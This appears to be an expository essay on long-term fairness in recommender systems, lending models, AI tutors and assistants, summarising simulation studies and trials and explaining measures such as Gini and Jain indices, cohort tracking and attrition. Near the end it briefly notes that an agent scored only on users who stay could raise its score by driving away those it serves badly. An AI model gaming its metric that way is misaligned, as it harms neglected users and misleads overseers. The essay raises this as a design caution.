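A rule that looks fair every time an agent applies it may still let a gap between users grow. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with. Of its 1,000 members, 65 per cent belonged to a majority group, whose members began with 30 per cent more connections on average than those in the minority. The simulation assumed that people with larger networks look at suggestions more often and accept more of them, and that people prefer to connect with others who are similar to them or share their connections.

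With no fairness rule, the majority's lead grew from 30 to 60 per cent over 2,500 steps. The gap in network size also grew under both of the fairness rules tested. The first rule gave the average member of each group equal exposure in other people's lists. This lowered the majority's share of exposure from 75.5 to 66.3 per cent, close to its share of the members. The second rule gave the average member of each group an equal chance of gaining a connection by appearing in a list, and the gap grew more slowly than under the first. Minority members gained an average of 2.1 more connections under the first rule than with no rule, and 2.6 more under the second.

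Both rules failed because they covered only the people who appeared in suggestions, and connections also depend on the people who see them. Majority members still looked at more suggestions and accepted more of them. An office assistant could have the same problem if it answered every request equally well but one group made far more requests, perhaps because the assistant had served that group better in the past.

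Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler model in which each new member makes one connection. Suppose members of both groups favour connecting within their own group by 70:30, and 35 per cent of members belong to the minority. In the long run, the average majority member has about 13 per cent more connections than the average minority member, or about 8 per cent more with equal exposure. In this model the gap eventually stops growing by itself, whereas the main simulation ended while the gap was still widening. A growing gap may therefore have a limit, and the size of that limit can matter more than how fast the gap grows at first.

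### Steering a recommender

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as thermostats, which measure their results and adjust what they do next. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, apply it to fairness. They argue that a recommender should aim to be fair over time, without having to be fair at every step, and should take into account how its suggestions change users.

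One of their examples has 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. In each round, a user in group 1 has a 40 per cent chance of getting a recommendation and a user in group 2 has a 50 per cent chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. A newcomer's chance of belonging to group 1 equals that group's current share of users, which starts at 49.5 per cent. On average, the share falls to 47 per cent after one round and to about 26 per cent after ten, and it keeps falling until the group has nearly disappeared. If half of the newcomers always came from group 1, its share would instead level off at about 45 per cent.

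To prevent this, a recommender can plan ahead. If $v_t$ records how active each group is, and $\beta$ is the policy, the aim is

$$\max_\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,U\big(v_t,\beta(v_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_{t+1}=f\big(v_t,\beta(v_t)\big).$$

The function $U$ scores usefulness and fairness together, and $f$ describes how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's activity. The recommender may then give a neglected group more exposure now, despite some immediate loss, because its members will be more active later. An agent that maximised only the total benefit might do the same if it looked far enough ahead and knew $f$.

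A simpler method works towards a target that somebody has already set, such as a certain amount of exposure for each group of creators over $T$ steps. The recommender raises an item's score in proportion to how far its group has fallen behind schedule:

$$\text{new score}=\text{relevance}+\gamma\max\Big(0,\ \frac{t-1}{T}\,\varepsilon-\text{exposure so far}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target and $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the target is 100 units of exposure in ten days and a group has had 40 by the start of day six, when it should have had 50. If $\gamma$ is 0.02, its items get a bonus of 0.2. This costs less than meeting the target every day, because the group can catch up on days when its items suit the people who visit.

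De Pasquale and colleagues say that fairness can improve a recommender's overall performance, but one of their examples shows that this depends heavily on the details. In that example, three groups of users choose among three creators, and the table gives each user's benefit from each creator.

| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
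| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user sees one creator. At first it's best to show creator 1 to groups 1 and 2 and creator 2 to group 3, which gives each user 0.9 units. But creators are likely to leave if fewer than about 10 per cent of users see them, and creator 2 reaches less than 5 per cent. Once creator 2 leaves, group 3 gets 0.2 units per user, a total loss of 7 units per round for the group.

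Suppose the recommender guarantees every creator 10 per cent of the audience, or 21 users. It then has to show creator 2's work to 11 people in group 2, and creator 3's work to 21 people who get nothing from it. The resulting loss is 24.4 units per round, far more than group 3 stands to lose. A better rule sets each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value that creator. This rule hardly promotes creator 3, so the loss falls to about 5.5 units.

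Even the better rule doesn't clearly raise the total. In this model, a creator who reaches 10 per cent of users has only an even chance of staying. Raising creator 2's audience to 13 per cent increases that chance to about 95 per cent, but users in the other groups lose 8.65 units per round, which is more than group 3 can gain. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would readily accept this loss, since it is about 0.04 per user in the other groups, but a utilitarian would let creator 2 leave.

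Fairness can also conflict with engagement when recommendations change what people want. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a user's interest in a topic lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it part of the way towards the content shown. Users above 0.5 see content at 1, and users below 0.5 see content at 0. If interest moves a tenth of the way each time, users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. Sometimes showing users random content keeps them closer together, but it also lowered engagement in the simulation. De Pasquale and colleagues conclude that the best fairness rule depends on how users and creators respond.

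### Fairness rules that do harm later

A fairness rule can even hurt the group it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined this with a model of bank loans, in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The average change in group $j$'s scores is

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x\pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

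where $\pi_j(x)$ is the proportion of the group with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ is the fraction of those people who get loans, and $\Delta(x)$ is the change that a borrower with that score can expect.

Suppose repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, while the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default.

| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected gain | Expected change in score |
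|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.5 | +18.75 |
| 50% | −2 | −37.5 |

The bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83 per cent, but borrowers' scores rise on average whenever it is above 67 per cent. A bank that cares only about profit therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help. A rule that makes the bank lend more often to a disadvantaged group helps at first, because the extra loans go to people between those two figures. If the rule requires still more lending, the bank lends to people who will probably default, and the group's average score can end up lower than if the bank had only sought profit.

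Liu and colleagues show that this can happen when a rule requires equal lending rates for both groups. The risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank would rather make some bad loans to a few people than refuse good loans to many. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay often leads to more cautious lending, but it can also do harm, and in some cases the disadvantaged group gets fewer loans than it would if the bank only maximised profit. The case for both rules is stronger if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, since it then starts out lending too little.

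Their alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This avoids loans that would hurt the borrowers, but it requires a good estimate of how a loan affects them. A tutoring system that gave all its pupils equally hard exercises would need a similar estimate, because an exercise that helps one pupil may only discourage another.

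Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy is also better for the lender once loans have changed people's scores. They simulated 500,000 white and Black applicants using American credit data and the gains and losses in the table above. They also assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model it has no effect.

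In one set of tests, the fairness rule was to reduce the higher of the two groups' rejection rates. Giving fairness little or no weight was a mistake even for the lender, because after one round of loans some fairer policy did at least as well both for the lender and on fairness. That policy lowered the score Black applicants needed from about 655 to 580 and left the requirement for white applicants unchanged. When a repaid loan raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, the best cutoff for Black applicants was lower still, at about 550.

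A rule that equalised the two groups' rejection rates also raised the score white applicants needed, from about 600 to 700 at one setting. Under this rule, though, the lender made the most money when it gave fairness no weight, so levelling down reduced its profit as well as harming the applicants it refused.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which a system looked better because people had become worse off. They assumed that credit scores could never rise and that a default lowered them by 150 points. Under these assumptions, lending to more Black applicants who were unlikely to repay reduced the group's average chance of repayment. The lender's decisions still became more accurate, because it correctly refused more of these applicants the next time. A designer who tracked only accuracy would think the policy was working.

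### From simulations to real users

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, also uses the phrase "simulated results" for the evidence that feedback loops make popular items even more popular. Mansoury and colleagues had no live platform to experiment on. Three of the four researchers behind the connection study worked at LinkedIn, but the team still chose a simulation, partly because live tests are slow and can hurt people, and partly because members of a network affect one another, which makes it hard to keep a comparison group separate. De Pasquale and colleagues say that the field lacks long-run data and validated models of how users respond.

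The simulations show that gaps can grow under fairly simple assumptions, but they don't show how often this happens. In each simulation, the researchers chose how strongly users respond to poor service or how quickly the system adapts to them. A moderate change in such a number can reverse the result, as the example of the 55:45 split shows.

A company with enough users could measure these numbers. It could train several versions of a system on different mixtures of data, as Hashimoto and colleagues did, and assign real users to them at random. Comparing the versions would show how much a group's service depends on its share of the data. Following the users for a year would show how many leave when service gets worse, as long as the company kept counting those who left. It would also need to record who joined, since newcomers can close or widen a gap. On a social network, the company would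 have to assign whole communities to each version, so that people using different versions rarely met.

Whether small gaps grow by themselves probably depends on the kind of agent. If a recommender retrains every day on its users' clicks, losing users leads directly to worse service. This feedback loop may be much weaker for an office assistant if its developers don't retrain it on the office's requests. The loop would then work mainly through what the assistant remembers about each person, so a colleague who gave up on it early and later came back would find that it knew less about her work than about everyone else's.

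## How to measure gaps that open over time

Anyone who follows users for a year to see whether a gap grows must first decide what to compare. They could compare the service each user received (such as hours or tokens), the quality of the agent's output (such as the share of its answers that were correct), or each user's gain (how much better off she is than she would have been without the agent).

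### One tool, unequal gains

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya free use of an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers asked everyone about profits and revenue three times beforehand and four times in the two months or so afterwards. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had started below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse than similar owners with the guide, while those who had started above it did about 15 per cent better. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between them.

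Usage counts would not have revealed this gap, because among owners who asked the assistant anything about business, both groups asked roughly one question a week. Comparing the answers would not have revealed it either, because both groups received similar advice. In 2024 the researchers suspected that struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, points instead to which advice owners chose to follow. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, explains that weaker businesses more often took generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more.

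It is hard to call the assistant's treatment of these owners fair when it left half of them poorer than a booklet would have. Someone who thinks an agent owes its users only equal service could still call it fair. An operator who measured only usage and answers would never learn that these owners were worse off, or that the fairness of the service was in question.

Tutoring programs have sometimes helped weaker users more. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that taught primary-school children about volume and learned when to give a hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley. In the main study, the 258 children who used it improved by an average of 0.84 points on an eight-point test. The 68 who did the same exercises without the tutor or its story improved by 0.44, but chance could explain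 the difference (p = 0.2). The 41 tutored children who started with two points or fewer improved by 2.02.

Whether the weakest children did best depends on the measure. If the top score is 8, a child who goes from 2 to 4 gains more points than one who goes from 6 to 7, but a smaller share of the points she could have gained (a third rather than half). Ruan and colleagues report both measures because children who start near the top have little room to improve. The weakest group still had the lower final scores, averaging about 4 at most, while the strongest group had started at 6 or more.

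A larger trial in Taipei distinguishes more clearly between the service users receive and what they gain from it. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave high-school students on a five-month programming course the same lessons and the same chatbot. For half the students, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise from their earlier attempts and chats. The others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. Both groups completed almost the same number of exercises. On a written exam without AI, the adaptive exercises raised beginners' scores by 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.012), but raised the scores of students who already knew some Python by only 0.008 (p = 0.941).

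A significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ, so this result doesn't show that the algorithm narrowed the gap. The two p-values imply a p-value of roughly 0.13 for the difference between the effects. The Kenyan researchers tested the difference between their groups directly, so their evidence of unequal gains is stronger. Automated tutors also don't generally help weaker pupils more than stronger ones. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* cites a meta-analysis in which such systems were less effective for weaker pupils.

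### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

In these trials everyone's benefit was measured in the same unit, such as exam marks or shillings. There is no such common unit when an office assistant helps one person write code and another plan a conference. Robbins argued that nobody can observe two people's minds to check which person is more satisfied. If he was right, it isn't clear that a gap between these two colleagues' benefits means anything.

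Sen thought that rough comparisons between people were often enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he considers the burning of Rome, which Nero enjoyed. We can't say exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with another Roman's misery, but on any reasonable comparison the fire made Romans worse off in total. Sen therefore proposed allowing a range of exchange rates between people's benefits and relying on the conclusions that hold at every rate in that range.

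We can apply this to policies A (12, 8, 1), B (9, 6, 3) and C (5, 5, 4). Suppose a unit of user 3's return could be worth between half and twice as much as a unit of anyone else's. A then has the largest sum at every rate in that range, because B overtakes it only above 2.5. Under maximin, A is never the best policy. C is best up to a rate of about 1.67, and B is best above that.

Designers usually have to rely on stand-ins for benefit, and each can mislead in its own way:

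- *Ratings* are easy to collect, but one person's 4 may be another's 5. Changes in a person's own ratings are safer to compare than levels. Even those can hide neglect, since people who get used to poor service may stop marking it down.
- *Task success* allows a fair comparison if users bring similar tasks. If one colleague asks harder questions, a lower success rate may not mean that the agent serves her badly. The Kenyan trial also shows that good-looking answers can lead to bad results.
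- *Continued use* tells us that someone expects the agent to be worth her time, but she may be wrong. Some of the Kenyan owners went on using an assistant that was probably costing them money. Someone else may stop because she has learned what she needed.

The work a user has to do to get a good result also matters. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviews measures of fairness based on effort, most of them designed for decisions such as loans. One compares the average effort that rejected people in different groups would need to be approved. Another compares the share of rejected people in each group who could be approved with a limited amount of effort, which is less sensitive to a few extreme cases.

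For an assistant, effort could mean the number of attempts before a user gets a usable answer. Suppose the four people in one group need 2 attempts each, and the four in another need 1, 1, 1 and 5. Both groups average 2 attempts, but after 2 attempts everyone in the first group has an answer, while a quarter of the second group still doesn't.

### Ratio, Gini and Jain

Once there is a number for each user, an index can summarise how unequal the numbers are. The simplest is the *worst-to-best ratio*, the lowest return divided by the highest. The *Gini coefficient*, which earlier comparisons called the Gini index, uses the differences between all pairs of users:

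$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|u_i-u_j|}{2n^2\bar u},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average return. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one user out of very many has everything. *Jain's index*, which the computer scientist Raj Jain and his colleagues devised for computer networks, is

$$J=\frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

It is 1 when everyone has the same amount. If $k$ of $n$ users share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is $k/n$.

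For policy A, the differences between users are 4, 11 and 7, which add up to 22. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 44/(2 × 9 × 7) = 0.35. Jain's index is 21²/(3 × 209) = 0.70.

| Policy | Returns | Sum | Worst-to-best ratio | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 8, 1 | **21** | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B | 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| C | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | **0.80** | **0.05** | **0.99** |

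C is the most equal by all three indices but has the smallest total. A designer who uses one of these indices as a target therefore risks levelling down, and should always report the total and the lowest return alongside it.

Kumar and Yeoh describe a common way to combine the two, which is to maximise $(1-\beta)$ times the total plus $\beta$ times a fairness score. The effect of $\beta$ is hard to judge from its value alone because the total and the fairness score have different scales. With Jain's index as the score, A has the highest combined value until $\beta$ reaches about 0.95, B has the highest from there to about 0.97, and C has the highest beyond that. A designer who chose 0.9 to put fairness first would therefore get A, the policy with the largest total.

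The indices can also disagree about which group is more unequal. Suppose nine users in one office have returns of 10 each and one has 2, while in another office five have 10 and five have 4. The first office is more unequal by the worst-to-best ratio (0.2 against 0.4), but the second is more unequal by the Gini coefficient (0.21 against 0.08). In a large group, the Gini coefficient can be close to zero even when one user is completely neglected. If one user in a thousand gets nothing and the rest have equal returns, the coefficient is only 0.001.

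All three are relative measures, so they stay the same if everyone's return doubles. The return gap is an absolute measure. If two groups' returns go from 10 and 5 to 20 and 10, the gap grows from 5 to 10 while the ratio stays at a half. Anyone who reports that a gap is growing should say whether they mean the absolute or the relative gap.

### Following a gap from month to month

An inequality index calculated across all users can mislead when they joined at different times. Suppose an agent gives everyone 10 units a month. Two users have been there for a year and two for a month, so their totals are 120, 120, 10 and 10. The Gini coefficient of these totals is 0.42, although the agent treats all four users alike. The following procedure avoids this and several other mistakes.

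1. *Fix the cohorts.* Group users by the month they joined, and compare people only with others in the same cohort. If the comparison is between strong and weak users, or between departments, assign everyone at the start and don't move them later.
2. *Plot two lines for each group.* One shows the average return since joining and the other the average over a recent period, such as the last four weeks. If the monthly gap shrinks from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, the cumulative gap still grows from 4 to 7, 9 and 10. The agent is getting fairer, but nobody has made up for the earlier neglect.
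3. *Estimate the trend.* Let $D_t$ be the difference between two groups' average benefits in week $t$, and fit the line $D_t=a+bt$. The slope $b$ is the number of units by which the gap widens each week.
4. *Attach a margin of error to the slope.* A computer can draw people at random from the records, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the slope a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the likely range. It should draw whole people with all their weeks, because one person's weeks resemble one another.
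5. *Keep everyone in the count*, including people who have stopped using the agent.

The margin of error depends heavily on the number of people. Suppose each person's weekly benefit varies with a standard deviation of 5, independently from week to week. With 50 people in each group, twelve weeks of data give a margin of error of about ±0.16 units per week for the slope, so a gap that widens by 0.2 units a week would be just detectable. With five people in each group, the margin is about ±0.52, and the gap could widen by more than five units over the twelve weeks before anyone could be confident that it had widened.

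When groups are defined by how well people did at the start, the gap between them tends to narrow by itself, because some low scorers merely had a bad day and do better next time whatever the agent does. A comparison group without the agent solves this, because its gap narrows in the same way. Otis and colleagues plotted strong and weak businesses with and without the assistant over all seven surveys. The assistant's effect on the gap is the gap among its users minus the gap among the others. It raised the performance of strong businesses by 0.19 standard deviations and lowered that of weak ones by 0.09, so it widened the gap by about 0.27 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

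Most employers won't withhold an assistant from half their staff, but they can often introduce it to different teams at randomly chosen times and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting.

### People who leave

When badly served users leave, the figures can look better. Suppose two groups of four users join in the same month. Everyone in group 1 gets a benefit of 10 every month. In group 2, two users get 10 and two get 6, and the two who get less leave before month 6.

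| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Group 2 | 10, 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, left, left |
| Gap among current users | 2 | **0** |
| Gap among all who joined | 2 | **5** |

The gap has more than doubled because half of group 2 now gets nothing, but a dashboard that covers only active users would show that the gap had closed.

Counting leavers as zero is correct if benefit means the gain over not having the agent, apart from any lasting effects of what they learned or did while using it. Leaving can then be an improvement, since a Kenyan owner whom the assistant was making poorer would go from a negative number to zero. If benefit means how well off people are, someone has to ask the leavers how they are doing now. When they don't answer, the honest course is to calculate the gap under both the lowest and highest plausible values. In the example, these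 might be 0 and 6, which would give gaps of 5 and 2.

Otis and colleagues lost few participants. Of their 640, 622 answered all four later surveys, and the results were much the same with or without the other 18. In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues analysed only 770 of 1,047 students, leaving out those who had dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose programme wasn't comparable. They found no significant difference in losses between the adaptive and fixed versions, which supports their comparison of the two. But if the beginners who struggled most dropped out of both versions, the gain of 0.215 applies only to beginners who persisted.

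An agent that learns from its own results needs the same protection. If its score covers only people who stay, it can raise the score by driving away those it serves badly. When Ruan and colleagues trained their maths tutor, they subtracted 8 points, the full value of the test, whenever a child quit.

### Tests without memory

Developers usually test a language model by sending it questions one at a time, with no record of earlier conversations. Such a test can't detect a gap that comes from what an assistant has stored about its users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared this kind of test with real accounts. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any memory.

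Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine the answers varied more across real accounts than across memoryless models. Asked to recommend companies, the memoryless models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time and the clothing firm Patagonia 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in real accounts. Answers from real accounts also varied more on two medical questions that have a correct answer, and on one of these they included all four possible choices.

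To test how much this could affect accuracy, Wang and colleagues gave models 514 exam questions with different simulated users. The model's context contained a real person's old conversations for some users and an invented profile for others. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without memory, by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without memory.

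This is good evidence that a test without memory can misjudge what users get, but not that any particular group gets less, since different recommendations may suit different people. The researchers also picked benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied, and they visited each account only once, so they couldn't see whether accounts drifted apart. Tests that insert a name or an invented profile can't show this drift either. A tester writes the profile in one go, whereas a real memory builds up over months from what the user asked and how the assistant replied.

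A designer could measure gaps that open over time by asking the same questions every few months through a sample of consenting users' accounts and, on the same day, through a new account. Subtracting the new account's score from each user's score removes the effect of changes to the model. Suppose a new account scores 80 in January and 82 in June, while user 1's account goes from 80 to 84 and user 2's from 80 to 79. By June, memory has raised user 1's score by two points and lowered user 2's by three, which leaves a gap of five points. A test without memory would miss this gap and suggest that the agent had improved for everyone. The test questions mustn't enter the accounts' memories, or later results will partly reflect earlier tests.

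Wang and colleagues recommend simulated users as a cheaper substitute, and want AI companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles. But simulations need checking against real accounts, because invented profiles in their study tended to make recommendations even more varied than real use did.

### Small teams, noise and privacy

Measured inequality partly reflects luck. Suppose many users all get the same average benefit of 10 a week, with a standard deviation of 5 from week to week. The Gini coefficient of their totals will be about 0.14 after four weeks and about 0.04 after a year, so measured inequality will fall even though the system was perfectly fair throughout. One check is to rank users by their total benefit in odd weeks and again by their total in even weeks. If the same users come last both times, the agent is probably neglecting them, but if the order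 changes at random, it probably isn't neglecting anyone.

Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If a designer runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5 per cent level, and no group is really worse off, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent gap. In a second study, Ruan and colleagues compared seven low-scoring children who had the tutor with a handful who didn't. The difference in improvement was significant on its own (p = 0.013) but not after a correction for the number of comparisons. A designer should name the few groups she is most worried about before looking at the data, and treat any other gap she finds as a reason to collect more data.

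These statistics are nearly useless for a team of three or four. A manager can learn more by reading a sample of each person's requests, with their permission, or by asking them what they have stopped bringing to the assistant.

Following people for months also produces a record of who asked for help, how often and how well it went, and an employer could use that record to judge them. Publishing only averages doesn't fully protect anyone. If a team of five averages a benefit of 6, and the other four average 7 after one person leaves, anyone can work out that this person had been getting 2.

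A common way to protect privacy is to add random noise to published averages, in proportion to how far one person could shift them. If benefits run from 0 to 10, one person can shift the average of five people by 2 and the average of 500 by 0.02. Noise of about that size hides an individual in either group. It hardly affects the large group's average, but it can make the small group's average too inaccurate to use, and the small group may be the one whose neglect a designer most needs to detect. Pooling several months of data helps only if the noise doesn't have to grow to hide everything those months reveal about a person. For very small groups, it may be better to publish nothing and show each user her own record, with the service she received, how many attempts she needed and how both have changed since she joined.
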